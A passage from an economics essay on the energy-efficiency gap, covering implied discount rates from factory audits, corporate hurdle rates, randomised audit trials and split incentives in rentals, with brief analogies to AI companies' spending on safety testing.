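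A threshold implies a discount rate once the life of the project is known. A saving of one dollar a year for T years is worth (1/r) − 1/(r(1 + r)^T) dollars today at a discount rate of r. A project that only just satisfies the firm must cost exactly that much per dollar of yearly saving, and cost divided by yearly saving is the payback period, PB. So

PB = 1/r − 1/(r(1 + r)^T)

This formula is the reciprocal of the engineers' capital recovery rate. Economists use it to infer the discount rate from the projects that passed, rather than choosing a rate to test projects as an engineer would. With a ten-year life and r at 80 per cent, the first term is 1.25 and the second is less than 0.004, so the payback is close to the median of 1.2 years. The mean threshold of 1.4 years implies a discount rate of about 70 per cent, and a two-year rule implies about 50 per cent.

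The assumed life has little effect on the implied rates as long as it is fairly long. A life of five years lowers them by only about 5 per cent. A very short life lowers them much more, so if the manager expects to close the production line in two years, a threshold of 1.2 years implies a rate of about 42 per cent rather than 80.

The midpoint method can give a plant a threshold that it did not follow. The plant that refused a computer program in 1989 turned down a payback of about ten months and accepted one of more than three years. Based on those two projects alone, the method would put its threshold at about two years. The result also depends on which projects were recommended. If a plant chose among them at random, its midpoint would still tend to fall somewhere in the middle of the list, and it would tend to be short because most of the listed paybacks were short. Plants with no overlap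 between the paybacks they accepted and refused gave very similar results, but they had chosen from the same sort of list.

Managers' own accounts are better evidence for the figure. In the 1994 survey, 85 per cent of companies said that a payback of more than two years was financially unattractive, and the median limit was between a year and 18 months. The survey covered only companies that had refused a recommendation costing more than $5,000, so it may over-represent reluctant investors. But when the Alliance to Save Energy, a campaigning organisation, brought together 26 industrial participants in Boston, Houston and Portland, they also described two years as the usual limit, though larger companies sometimes accepted three. Firms do therefore demand short paybacks, even if the figure of 80 per cent is rough.

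### The reasons plants gave

Anderson and Newell tabulated the reasons auditors recorded for 12,147 projects rejected between 1991 and 2000. The most common reason, at 27.1 per cent, was that the plant was still considering the project, which is not really a refusal. "Other" was second, at 9.6 per cent. Most of the remaining reasons could describe either a sound decision or a bad one, as the possible readings in this table show.

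| Recorded reason | Share of rejected projects | If the plant was right | If the plant was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still considering | 27.1% | It expected better equipment or firmer prices | Nobody made time to decide |
| Too expensive initially | 7.1% | The money earned more elsewhere | A spending limit ignored the return |
| Lack of staff | 6.8% | Staff time was a hidden cost | Hiring help would have paid for itself |
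| Cash flow | 6.7% | Borrowing would have used up the saving | Lenders could not recognise a good project |
| Not worthwhile | 5.7% | The auditors had overestimated the saving | The manager underweighted it |
| Process or equipment changes | 4.2% | The change would have disrupted production | The manager disliked change |
| Bureaucratic restrictions | 2.0% | The checks stopped worse spending | Approval took more effort than the project |

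Anderson and Newell ran into the same difficulty when they grouped the reasons. As many as 93 per cent of the rejections could have been economic, meaning that the project was not worth it once all costs and risks were counted. But as many as 82 per cent could have been institutional, and 58 per cent could have come from a lack of finance. The shares add up to 233 per cent because many reasons fit several groups. The table can therefore support either the view that the plants were sensible or the view that they were badly run.

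The recorded reason also depended on who had read the audit report. In a survey of 355 companies that Woodruff and colleagues describe, financial risk was a more likely objection when only the plant manager had read the report, and a shortage of staff to analyse the project was more likely when only a corporate officer had. Plant managers and corporate officers may each have reported the part of the problem they could see from their own jobs.

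In a smaller set of 735 rejections, 48 per cent had a financial reason and about 47 per cent involved some change to production or working practices. The projects that plants turned down for an unsuitable return had an average payback of only 1.62 years. Participants at the industry meetings said they rarely changed a production process just to save energy, because a mistake could affect the quality or timing of their products. One energy manager who had looked into generating electricity on site got opposite advice from the equipment vendors and the local utility, and did not know whom to believe.

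Readers would need to treat an AI company's explanations with the same caution. "We did not have the staff" may mean that the only people able to run a danger test were busy with something more urgent, or that the company chose not to hire more of them. An outsider reading this in a public statement could not tell which.

### How firms are run

Firms are made up of people with different jobs and incentives, so a firm's payback limit may not reflect a single discount rate. Anderson and Newell cite the economist Stephen DeCanio's 1993 article on barriers within firms for the view that short payback limits may result from faults in management, such as badly designed incentives or managers who know more than their supervisors. For example, a manager who expects promotion in two years has little reason to champion a project that pays back in four, even if the owners would wait. The owners may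 also want a strict limit if they suspect that managers exaggerate the benefits of their favourite projects.

If management is part of the cause, well-run firms should use less energy, and two British studies found that they did. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues scored the management practices of more than 300 manufacturing firms in 2010. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with using about 17 per cent less energy per unit of output. Ralf Martin and colleagues interviewed managers at 190 plants for a 2012 study and found lower energy intensity where firms had climate-friendly management practices. Those practices were more common where an energy or environmental manager handled climate issues and was close to the chief executive.

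These are correlations, and good managers may work for firms with newer machines. To show that management itself saves energy, researchers need an experiment, like one later run in China. Still, the British findings fit a pattern Woodruff and colleagues noticed in the 1994 survey. Companies seemed more willing to accept projects above $5,000 when plant staff, who understood the equipment, and senior managers, who controlled the money, decided together than when either group decided alone.

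A similar division could exist at an AI company between the researchers who know what a test would reveal and the executives who set the launch date. This is a guess based on evidence from factories, but if it is right, a company's safety spending might depend on who takes part in the decision as well as on how much money the company has.

The newest large survey suggests that more firms value energy efficiency than act on it. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, surveyed 1,000 industrial firms in 14 countries in 2025. The IEA's *Unlocking the potential of energy efficiency* reports that nearly 80 per cent expected efficiency to give them a competitive advantage over the next five years. But fewer than a third had carried out an energy audit in the previous five years. Among firms with fewer than 100 employees, the share was 15 per cent.

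About 70 per cent of the firms reported a return above 10 per cent on the measures they had taken. This is weak evidence of a gap because the firms reported the returns themselves, the figure leaves out projects they turned down, and a 10 per cent return is far below what the audited plants in the United States required.

Firms were also less likely to follow through on more complicated projects. In US data on 55,000 measures from 2002 to 2024, they carried out about half of the "quick wins", such as better lighting controls, but only a third of the deeper upgrades, such as reusing waste heat. The average deeper upgrade saved about 5 per cent of costs and the average quick win about 2 per cent. The IEA names higher upfront costs, complexity and changes to production as possible reasons for the lower uptake of deeper upgrades. It also found that including benefits such as lower maintenance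 more than doubled total savings in 3,300 cases at small and medium-sized firms. Hidden benefits can therefore be as large as the energy saving, so counting only the hidden costs will make firms look more sensible than they are.

Size made a difference too. In the IEA's *Businesses see competitive value of energy efficiency* (2026), between 40 and 80 per cent of small and medium-sized firms said they could not carry out each type of improvement. Firms with more than 5,000 employees had the highest rate for every type. The audited factories may therefore not be typical of companies in general.

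### Hurdle rates at large companies

Most of the evidence so far comes from firms with at most a few hundred workers. *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) collects hurdle rates, the minimum returns that firms require, for much larger companies. Managers of listed companies sometimes mention these rates on quarterly conference calls with investors. Gormsen, Huber and a team of assistants read 74,000 paragraphs from calls held between 2002 and 2021, and recorded a hurdle rate only when a manager stated one explicitly.

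The average hurdle rate was 15.7 per cent, while the average cost of capital (what the companies believed they had to pay lenders and shareholders for money) was 8.4 per cent. Intuit, a software company, told investors in early 2014 that its cost of capital was 9 to 9.5 per cent and its hurdle rate was 15 per cent. In textbook theory, a company should accept any project that earns more than its cost of capital, so a company with a higher hurdle rate appears to be turning down profitable work.

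Much of the difference arises because many companies leave head-office costs out of their project estimates and raise the hurdle rate to compensate. Where Gormsen and Huber could be sure that the estimates included all such costs, the average hurdle rate was 11.5 per cent. That leaves a gap of about three percentage points, which is small compared with any gap found in the factories. On a ten-year project, a hurdle rate of 15.7 per cent allows a payback of almost five years, and one of 11.5 per cent allows nearly six.

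Hurdle rates also change slowly. When the cost of capital fell by one percentage point, companies on average had not cut their hurdle rates within two years, and had cut them by only a quarter of a point after three or four. Most companies revised their estimate of the cost of capital every year, so ignorance doesn't explain the delay. Many managers said that a stable rate protects investors by stopping executives from building empires when capital is cheap. According to *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), a summary by the same economists, the gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital was wider at companies that had little competition, were short of finance or faced organisational constraints.

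The hurdle rates affected how much companies invested. When the gap between a company's hurdle rate and its cost of capital widened by one percentage point, its investment rate over the following year was 0.8 points lower. But these figures cover investment in general. Gormsen and Huber did not measure whether companies hold energy projects, let alone safety projects, to a stricter standard than a new shop or factory.

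### A dollar due in three years

The rates from small factories and large companies lead to very different predictions about deferred payoffs. The table shows what a dollar received in one, three or ten years is worth today at each rate.

| Discount rate | Due in 1 year | Due in 3 years | Due in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (ordinary rate) | 91 cents | 75 cents | 39 cents |
| 11.5% (large companies, all overheads counted) | 90 cents | 72 cents | 34 cents |
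| 15.7% (large companies, as stated) | 86 cents | 65 cents | 23 cents |
| 80% (median audited plant) | 56 cents | 17 cents | 0.3 cents |

A company with a rate of 80 per cent would want almost six dollars of avoided losses in three years for each dollar it spent on safety today. At 10 per cent it would want $1.33. The company would almost never fund long-term safety research at the higher rate, since a benefit ten years away would have to be more than 350 times its cost. It might skip even a pre-release test. In the invented example with the $5 million delay, the expected saving is worth $9.1 million at 10 per cent but $5.6 million at 80 per cent, and the company would run the test only at the lower rate.

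A true payback rule is harsher on delayed benefits than an 80 per cent discount rate. The 80 per cent figure comes from energy projects that save a similar amount every year, and a payback limit and a discount rate select the same investments only when savings are that steady. Safety work may bring in nothing for three years and then prevent one large loss. At a discount rate of 80 per cent, preventing that loss still counts for 17 cents in the dollar. Under a rule that the money must come back within 1.2 years, it counts for nothing, however large the loss. A larger expected benefit could therefore change the decision of an AI company that applies a high discount rate, but not of one that applies a fixed cut-off.

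The factories' rate is probably the wrong one to apply to a leading AI developer. The average audited plant had about 170 employees and $29 million in sales, and many plants could not easily find $10,000. A developer that spends billions on computing can find the cash for a $2 million test. The large companies' rates of 11.5 to 15.7 per cent are a better starting point, and at those rates a dollar due in three years is worth about 65 to 72 cents today. On that evidence, heavy discounting would explain little of why a rich company skips a test whose benefits arrive within a few years.

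Plant size had no measurable effect on adoption within the audited sample. All the plants were small or medium-sized, so this result is only weak evidence about whether money is the obstacle for companies thousands of times larger.

A company can also run short of things other than cash. An AI developer may have few people able to design a good danger test, and the computing power the test needs may be in demand for training the next model. If an extra week of that computing would earn a very high return elsewhere, the company could reasonably demand a very high return from safety work too. It would look as impatient as a small factory, but because of the hidden cost ξ, not because it undervalued the future. This is plausible because organisational constraints go with higher hurdle rates at large companies, but nobody has measured it for AI safety.

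A single company-wide hurdle rate could also lead even a patient developer to undervalue safety tests. Gormsen and Huber note that most firms use only one rate. That rate includes compensation for the risk that the firm's ordinary projects do badly when the whole economy does. An accident with one company's model has little connection to the state of the economy, so standard finance theory implies discounting the avoided loss at a rate closer to the interest on safe bonds. At 4 per cent, a dollar due in three years is worth 89 cents today, compared with 65 at the average stated hurdle rate. A developer that judged safety tests by the hurdle rate it uses for new products would therefore run too few to maximise its own profits. The argument is weaker for a catastrophe large enough to harm the whole economy.

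### True savings and unaided decisions

Every implicit discount rate from the audits depends on the auditors' estimates of the savings, which hardly anyone checked. Anderson and Newell searched the comments on nearly 40,000 projects and found usable figures for actual costs or savings in only 210. When remarks in words are counted too, savings were higher than the auditors had predicted in 121 cases and lower in 83. These comments don't suggest that the auditors exaggerated the savings, but too few plants left one to tell whether they did.

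If the true savings were half what the auditors predicted, the median payback threshold would be 2.4 years rather than 1.2, and the implicit discount rate would be about 40 per cent rather than about 80. A manager who had learned to distrust such estimates might demand a predicted payback of one year to get an actual payback of two. Plants did seem content with what they had installed. In the 1994 survey, 83 per cent of the measures were still in place, and in a 1991 follow-up, plants had dropped only 4 per cent after four to seven years. But neither follow-up metered energy use, so these figures do not show how much energy the measures saved.

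The adoption rate of 53 per cent is just as hard to interpret as a measure of the audits' effect. It may overstate the effect, because some plants would have replaced the equipment anyway during routine maintenance. Anderson and Newell thought that the audits had prompted or hastened most of the adopted projects, but they could not say how many plants would have gone ahead without an audit. The figure could also be too low. In the 1994 survey, companies had eventually carried out 12 per cent of the recommendations they had at first passed over, and in the 1991 follow-up, some firms had installed efficient lighting in new warehouses that the audits had not covered.

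Comments in the files also suggest that some managers already knew about a recommended project and used the audit report to convince their superiors. A safety team at an AI company might use an outside evaluation in the same way, and a list of accepted recommendations would not show which dangers the company already knew about. To measure the effect of the factory audits themselves, researchers would have had to audit only some of the plants that applied and then compare metered energy use in the two groups.

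## Field experiments and measured returns

The US audit records show which projects plants turned down, but economists needed experiments to learn whether the plants were right to do so and what they would have done without an audit.

Allcott and Greenstone argued in 2012 that much of the evidence on the gap fell short of modern standards because it came from engineers' calculations or from studies without random assignment, and they called for randomised trials. In a randomised trial of energy audits, chance decides who gets one. Those who get an audit and those who don't would on average have behaved alike without it, so a large difference between them later is probably due to the audit.

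A free energy audit should make firms invest much more if ignorance is stopping them, but it should make little difference if the obstacle is hidden costs or inflated projections of savings. To find out whether the projections are inflated, researchers also have to measure energy use after installation.

### Free audits for factories

The largest test of whether ignorance keeps firms from saving energy took place among textile and chemical plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Nicholas Ryan (2015) described it in a draft called *Is There An Energy-Efficiency Gap?* Energy consultants approached 925 plants, and about half were interested. Most of the uninterested plants that gave a reason were worried about the confidentiality of their data. Ryan then excluded the largest electricity users, which left a sample of 435 plants. On average, these plants had 83 employees and spent about $200,000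 a year on energy, or 11 per cent of sales.

Ryan offered free audits to 219 of these plants, chosen at random. Engineers spent about six working days at each plant measuring its boilers, motors and other equipment, then gave the owner or manager a report that ranked possible projects by their projected return. They recommended 1,959 measures to the 173 plants that completed an audit. The median measure cost $361 and had a projected return of 104 per cent a year. Together, the measures were expected to cut the plants' energy bills by 11 per cent.

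At least a year later, the plants that had been offered an audit had invested $368 more in energy-saving equipment and maintenance than the control group, which had invested $762 without help. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could easily have been due to chance.

Ryan compared the $368 increase with what a manager who believed the audit would have invested. An earlier study had found that medium-sized Indian firms earned about 105 per cent a year on extra capital, so Ryan assumed that such a manager would accept every project with at least that projected return. Those projects would have required $10,419 per audit. Some plants refused the audit and some in the control group bought their own, so the offer raised the share of audited plants by only 67 percentage points. The benchmark was therefore $6,981 per plant. Even the top of the usual margin of error for the actual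 increase, about $870, was only an eighth of that.

Ryan thought it unlikely that the consultants were incompetent. They were among the best in the region and normally charged about twice what control plants paid for their own audits. How much a plant invested also did not depend much on which consultant it had.

A staff shortage does not seem to be the whole explanation either. Ryan offered 83 of the audited plants a free engineer for about 12 days to help them buy and install the equipment. Only 35 per cent followed through, mostly because the others had lost interest in the recommendations. But too few plants took part for the trial to measure how much difference an engineer makes.

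Ryan preferred the explanation that adopting any measure has a fixed cost, such as stopping production or retraining workers, that the audits left out. This is the hidden cost ξ in Allcott and Greenstone's model, and it matters most for small projects, which save little money even when their percentage returns are high. For example, a $361 measure with a return of 104 per cent saves $375 a year. If disruption and management time add $1,000 to its cost, the return falls to 28 per cent. A project a hundred times larger with the same fixed cost would still return 101 per cent.

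The direct evidence for fixed costs is thin. Ryan found that a few plants seemed to account for most of the extra investment, as one would expect if plants acted on the advice only when they were making large changes anyway. The draft reports an increase of about $72,000 at the 95th percentile of investment. But if a twentieth of the plants had each invested that much more, the average would have risen by about $3,600, not $368. The $72,000 may actually be in rupees, which would make it about $1,600, and in any case the increase was not significant at the usual level. Ryan also could not rule out that the consultants had exaggerated the savings, because the plants had installed too little of the equipment to test this.

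### What changed in the later versions

Ryan kept the $368 result in a 2016 draft but gave more attention to the audited plants' hiring of more skilled staff and longer use of their equipment. *Energy Productivity and Energy Demand* (Ryan, 2018) made these changes its main subject. Plants offered an audit ran their equipment for about 1.1 hours a day longer than the control group and spent $21,000 a year more on managers and technical staff. After two years, they were using 9.5 per cent more electricity, although that increase could be due to chance.

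The main text of the 2018 version no longer offers fixed costs as the explanation, but it still reports no clear increase in investment in the types of equipment that auditors commonly recommended. The audits did have an effect, though, because $21,000 a year in skilled pay is far more than $368 in equipment. The managers may have learned useful lessons from the consultants and applied them to running the whole plant.

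The 2018 version also rules out the fall of about 10 per cent in electricity use that the auditors had projected. The plants had bought so little of what the auditors recommended that this is not a fair test of their engineering, but it does show that a government could not count on free audits to cut energy use. In Ryan's simulations, the audits raised textile plants' profits but left society worse off, because the plants used more energy and the harm from the extra pollution outweighed the extra profit. That result depends on the assumption that the audits affected the plants only by making their energy use more productive.

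### Advice that firms did follow

Free advice had a clearer effect in Jinan, in China's Shandong province. Karplus and Zhang (2022), in *When "Low-Hanging Fruit" Are Beyond Reach*, sorted 48 metal-machining firms into similar pairs and chose one from each pair at random. Two experts spent a day at each chosen firm and sent written recommendations within a month, concentrating on measures they expected to pay back within three years. Interviewers had already scored each firm's management from 1 to 5 on 18 questions, such as how well it set targets and monitored progress.

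The advice cut what firms paid per unit of electricity by 8 per cent on average, and Karplus and Zhang put the fall at 13 per cent for the worst-managed quarter. Almost all of the saving came from recommendations about transformers. Part of a firm's bill was a fixed fee based on either the size of its transformer or the maximum load it had reported to the grid company. Many firms had reported a higher load than they ever used, and could cut the fee just by calling the company to correct the figure.

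For a treated firm with average electricity use, an 8 per cent lower price was worth roughly 300,000 yuan a year, or about 0.2 per cent of sales. The firms had missed this saving because they did not know about it, and most of those that could benefit acted once somebody told them. This advice may have worked, when most of the advice in Gujarat did not, because correcting a reported load has almost no fixed cost and the saving is certain.

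Firms whose management score was one standard deviation higher were 20 to 23 percentage points more likely to adopt a given recommendation. But better-managed firms saved less on the price of electricity, because they had already been closer to the cheapest tariff. Karplus and Zhang randomised the advice but not the quality of management, so the trial does not prove that good management causes adoption. The experts also gave better-managed firms more estimates of how much they would save, and that alone may have made the advice more persuasive.

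The central estimate was that electricity use rose by about 10 per cent, but with so few firms the margin of error also included a substantial fall. In the university article *To ensure energy audits help climate goals, target emissions* (Verret, 2025), Karplus explains that managers may use information from an audit to make energy cheaper and then use more of it. The firms improved their own finances, but the trial gives no sign that local air pollution fell.

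Another trial may help to show which obstacles keep firms from investing in energy efficiency. Bonan, Cattaneo and d'Adda (2025) registered *Energy audits in firms*, an experiment with about 230 small firms in Legnano, in northern Italy. One group watches a video about the benefits of audits, and another is also offered a free audit. The third group is offered the audit and told in advance about a municipal grant of up to €5,000 or €10,000 for energy-saving investments. If the video works about as well as the free audit, the firms mainly lacked information. If only the grant makes a difference, money was probably the obstacle. The trial was due to run until 31 December 2026, and its registration contains no results.

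### Savings on paper and on the meter

The largest experiment on actual savings studied homes rather than firms. It tested the US Weatherization Assistance Program, which pays for insulation, new furnaces and draught-proofing in low-income households. Auditors use software to project the savings from each measure in a house, and the program funds only measures whose projected savings exceed their cost.

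Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, studied 34,161 Michigan households that seemed to qualify for a public weatherisation programme. They could not refuse the benefit to eligible families, so they chose a quarter of the households at random, told them about the programme and helped them apply. Their staff made almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls, at a cost of over $1,000 for each extra home weatherised.

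Participation rose from less than 1 per cent to about 6 per cent, which is very low for free work worth about $5,000 per home. The paperwork may be part of the reason, since applicants had to supply utility bills, proof of earnings and the deeds to the house. Some households may also have doubted that they would be accepted, or that the work would do much good.

The small increase was still enough to estimate the savings. For example, if the whole encouraged group used 1 per cent less energy than the control group, and encouragement led an extra 5 per cent of the group to weatherise, each of those extra homes must have cut its use by about 20 per cent. That is close to what Fowlie and her co-authors found. The computer program had predicted much larger savings for the homes that joined because of the encouragement, as this table shows.

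| | Projected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved per year (million British thermal units) | 56 | 17 |
| Value of the energy saved per year | $653 | $232 |
| Private return if the measures last 16 years | about 12% a year | −2.3% a year |

The return is negative because the work cost $4,585, while the measured savings would total only about $3,700 over 16 years, even without discounting. The return to society was worse, at −7.8 per cent a year, because part of each household's saving was its contribution to the fixed costs of the gas and electricity networks, which other customers then had to pay. This outweighed the benefit of lower pollution from burning less gas.

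A household might save less energy than expected because cheaper heating leads it to keep the house warmer, which economists call the rebound effect. To check this, Fowlie and colleagues sent people to measure indoor temperatures. Weatherised homes were about 0.65 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, a difference that could be due to chance, and their thermostats were set slightly lower. The researchers thought the shortfall most likely came from the computer program used to predict savings. It had overestimated the homes' gas use before the work by more than 25 per cent, which made the predicted savings too large.

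Christensen, Francisco and colleagues (2021) studied a similar programme in Illinois in *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs*. They attributed up to 41 per cent of the shortfall to errors in the engineering model, mostly about wall insulation. Differences in workmanship could explain another 43 per cent, and rebound only 6 per cent. In Michigan, by contrast, more experienced contractors showed no sign of coming closer to the projected savings, although the measure of experience was imperfect.

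A low average return does not prove that there is no energy efficiency gap, because its meaning depends on whether the savings fell short mainly because the model was wrong or because the workmanship was poor. If the model was wrong, the savings were never available, and households that refused the work were right. If the workmanship was poor, the savings were available, and households that cannot tell good contractors from bad ones may refuse work that a good crew would have made worthwhile, which is an information failure.

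Fowlie and her co-authors cite a 2017 study by Allcott and Greenstone in which a home energy programme achieved only 29 per cent of the predicted gas savings. Projections are not always so inaccurate. Ryan's 2015 draft cites research on Florida's building code in which projected and actual savings matched well.

If factory projects delivered only 36 per cent of their projected savings, as the work in Michigan did, the median US plant's payback limit would be about 3.3 years instead of 1.2, and its implicit discount rate about 27 per cent instead of 80. In Gujarat, a projected return of 104 per cent would fall to about 37 per cent, far below the 105 per cent that similar firms could earn on other investments. Managers there would then have been right to refuse the projects, even without fixed costs. Nobody has shown that the factory projections were this inaccurate, and the few comments in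 the US files suggest they were not. However, none of these studies metered the savings from individual factory projects.

### The argument over the size of the gap

People who accept the same meter readings can still disagree about whether an investment is worthwhile. Allcott and Greenstone concluded that the gap is much smaller than engineers claim. The American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, which promotes energy efficiency, replied with *Comments on the July 2012 Revision of "Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?"* (Nadel and Langer, 2012), which accused them of choosing the assumptions that best suited their case.

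One dispute was over an earlier estimate that weatherising a home cost $2,600 and saved $260 a year. Allcott and Greenstone pointed out that the household only gets its money back if the improvements last ten years, but earns a return of 7.8 per cent if they last 20. Nadel and Langer replied that the evaluation behind these figures had assumed 20 years and a discount rate of 2.9 per cent. The work is a good investment on those assumptions, which make the savings worth about $3,900 today, but a poor one over ten years at a discount rate of 7 per cent, which makes them worth about $1,800.

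Nadel and Langer had some evidence for the longer life they assumed, since one study found that savings had declined by only 14 per cent after six years. Their discount rate of 2.9 per cent is harder to defend as a way to measure the energy efficiency gap, which concerns the household's own costs. The rate came from government guidance on public spending, and few poor families can borrow at that rate. The right rate is closer to the one at which the household could borrow.

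Nadel and Langer made a similar complaint about programmes in which electricity companies pay customers to save energy. Allcott and Greenstone's main text put the programmes' cost at 5.0 to 6.1 cents per kilowatt-hour saved, using discount rates of 5 and 7 per cent. The same study had found 3.0 to 4.1 cents at rates of 0 and 3 per cent, but Allcott and Greenstone put this in a footnote. Nadel and Langer noted that even 6 cents was less than the cost of electricity from a new power station. Allcott and Greenstone replied that customers also pay part of the cost of the new equipment. Nadel and Langer accepted this from the customer's point of view, but argued that the companies run the programmes because they are cheaper than building power stations.

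The later Michigan trial supports Allcott and Greenstone on weatherisation, although Greenstone was an author of both studies. Even if the improvements last 20 years and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the savings were worth only about three-quarters of what the work cost. Nadel and Langer had also objected that Allcott and Greenstone left the comfort of a warmer home out of their calculations. The Michigan researchers valued the extra warmth at no more than about $2 a year, but they did not count the benefit of fewer draughts.

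The Michigan results don't settle whether car buyers undervalue fuel savings. Nadel and Langer cite a review of 28 studies, about half of which found that buyers significantly undervalue these savings, while the rest found that buyers value them about fully or too much. The Michigan results also provide little evidence about firms. For firms, the clearest gap measured in these trials was in the Shandong firms' electricity tariffs. It was small compared with the firms' sales, and much smaller than the 23 per cent of its energy that McKinsey estimated the United States could profitably save.

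### Accidents do not appear on a meter

There seems to be no similar trial with AI companies, so any lesson for them is an inference. The closest thing to an energy audit is an evaluation by outside specialists who give the company a list of the model's weaknesses. If AI companies behave like the plants in Gujarat, they will leave many of those weaknesses unfixed. Fixing one may mean retraining the model, repeating other tests and moving the launch date, and much of that work is the same however small the danger. A company might sensibly decide against fixing ten small weaknesses one at a time but fix them together during a training run it had already planned.

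The Shandong result suggests that a company will act first on advice that is easy to follow and saves it money. For example, it might change a setting that annoys customers but leave a weakness that mainly endangers other people. The change could improve how the company is run, as the new tariffs did, without making the public any safer.

The projected benefit of safety work may also be wrong, for the same reasons as in weatherisation. A filter that stops nearly every attack in the laboratory may stop far fewer once real attackers reword their requests. A good filter that is badly installed may protect only some of the company's products. A company that feels safer may also release a model more widely, much as the Gujarat plants ran their machines for longer.

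Overestimating the benefits of safety work weakens a company's own reason to do it more than it weakens society's. In the earlier invented example, a pre-release test cost $7 million, including $5 million in delay and staff time, and was worth $9.1 million to the company. If the test prevented only 36 per cent of the projected harm, matching the share of projected savings that the Michigan work delivered, it would be worth $3.3 million to the company, which would then be financially better off skipping it. With harm to other people included, the test would still be worth $16.4 million, more than twice its full cost. The true figure for safety work could be lower or higher than 36 per cent, and a test might even prevent more harm than projected.

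Fowlie and her co-authors could detect the shortfall because they had several years of monthly meter readings for every house. Rare accidents provide far less data. Suppose a safety test cuts a company's chance of a serious accident from 5 per cent a year to 3 per cent. By the standard formula, a one-year trial with a good chance of detecting the difference would need about 1,500 companies that run the test and 1,500 that do not, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

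Frequent, smaller harms are easier to study. A company could switch on a new filter for a random half of its users and compare how often each half obtains dangerous material, though it might not want to leave the other half unprotected. It cannot do the same for a pre-release test, which affects everyone who uses the model, or for research that may pay off in a different model years later. A company that runs the test and then has a year without an accident learns very little, because it would have had a 95 per cent chance of an accident-free year anyway.

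## Split incentives in leases, freight and the AI supply chain

In the factory studies, the firm that paid for a measure would also get the savings. When a business rents an office, charters a ship or builds a product on another company's AI model, often one party would pay for a measure and the other would benefit. Economists can measure how much this matters for buildings and ships because the owner pays the energy bill under some contracts and the user pays it under others.

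### How the incentive splits

Suppose that an efficient boiler costs a landlord $6,000 more than an ordinary one and saves gas with a present value of $9,000. Call the extra cost c, the saving S and the present value of any extra rent R. A landlord who pays the gas bill buys the efficient boiler if

R + S > c

If the tenant pays the bill, the landlord buys it only if

R > c

If the tenant knew how much the efficient boiler would save, they would pay up to $9,000 in extra rent, and the landlord could still profit from buying it. If the tenant couldn't tell, they might offer only $3,000, and the landlord would choose the ordinary boiler. R/S, the share of the saving that returns to the investor, is then a third. A low R/S has the same effect as a low γ, the weight on future savings in Allcott and Greenstone's model, even though this landlord is neither short-sighted nor mistaken.

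Split incentives can also lead tenants to waste energy. A tenant whose rent includes heating pays nothing extra for opening a window instead of turning down the radiator, so they tend to use too much gas. If the tenant pays the bill instead, they have a reason to save gas, but the landlord has less reason to buy a better boiler. Both arrangements are common. *Utilities Included* (Jessoe, Papineau and Rapson, 2019) reports that about 20 per cent of occupants of US commercial buildings rent space with electricity included, while the other 80 per cent pay their own utility bills.

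It is hard to write a contract that rewards the landlord for buying the boiler and the tenant for turning it down, because the gas bill depends on the boiler, the weather and the tenant's habits, and neither party can easily separate them. If a landlord guarantees a low bill and the bill turns out high, the landlord can blame the open windows and the tenant can blame the boiler. A ship's fuel consumption is similarly hard to attribute. The usual figure assumes calm water, but Adland, Alger and colleagues point out in *Does fuel efficiency pay?* that ships burn more in real seas.

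An energy certificate removes some of the uncertainty about a building, but a landlord still does not know which applicants will use a lot of heat. For this reason, Lambin and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Energy Efficiency Gap in the Rental Housing Market* that certificates cannot fully solve the problem when landlords pay part of the bill.

### Offices and rented homes

Jessoe and her co-authors studied the monthly electricity bills of 1,074 commercial firms in Connecticut between October 2007 and May 2011. They compared how sharply electricity use rose in hot weather at firms that pay for their own electricity and at firms that don't. Simply comparing the two groups' bills would prove little, because the groups may differ in many other ways. Billing periods began on different days, so firms faced different weather even within the same billing month.

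The comparison captures both effects of the split incentives. Tenants who pay for their own electricity should use less air conditioning on a hot day, but their landlords may have installed less efficient cooling equipment, which would raise electricity use. Among the largest tenth of firms, the tenants' restraint had the greater effect. Jessoe and her co-authors estimated that moving these firms to tenant-paid contracts would cut their electricity use by about 3 per cent over a year, and by up to 14 per cent in summer.

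They found no measurable effect among the other 90 per cent of firms. Changing how a business uses electricity takes effort, which may not be worthwhile for a small bill. The result for large firms is fairly fragile because it depends on only 110 of them, including 19 whose landlords paid. The method could also miss equipment whose electricity use does not vary with the weather. If landlords neglected that equipment when tenants paid, the true saving would be smaller and could be zero.

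Before tenants can pay for their own electricity, the building needs a separate meter for each of them. Jessoe and colleagues calculated that the meters would pay for themselves in less than a year for the largest customers. Fixing the split incentive therefore required an investment with a short payback, which many owners had not made, although Connecticut's metering rules also affected which contracts they could choose.

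*Split Incentives in Residential Energy Consumption* (Gillingham, Harding and Rapson, 2012) compared rented and owner-occupied homes using 20,933 responses to a 2003 survey of California households. People who paid for their own heating were 16 per cent more likely to change the heating setting at night. Owner-occupied homes where the owner paid for heating were about 20 per cent more likely to have attic insulation and 13 per cent more likely to have wall insulation.

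Part of the insulation difference may have little to do with who pays. Owner-occupied homes whose residents did not pay for heating or cooling were 23 per cent more likely to have attic insulation, an effect at least as large as that difference. Gillingham and colleagues suggest that the managers who paid for energy in these buildings had also been involved in constructing them. They found only limited evidence that people who paid for their energy kept their homes cooler in winter.

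Changes in fuel prices provide a cleaner test of whether tenants know what they will pay for heat. Myers (2013), in *Does Asymmetric Information in Residential Rental Markets Lead to an Energy Efficiency Gap?*, compared oil-heated and gas-heated homes in the north-eastern United States. If oil becomes more expensive, informed tenants who pay for their own heating should accept an oil-heated flat only at a lower rent. If the landlord pays, tenants can see the full cost of living there from the rent. Myers found that rents changed with energy costs when landlords paid.

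The published version, *Asymmetric information in residential rental markets* (2020), also considers how often tenants move out and how much landlords invest in efficiency. Myers concluded that tenants were uninformed about energy costs and spent modestly more on energy as a result. *Split-incentives in energy efficiency investments?* (Singhal, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) cites Myers's estimate that energy use could be 1 to 3 per cent lower if tenants had the missing information.

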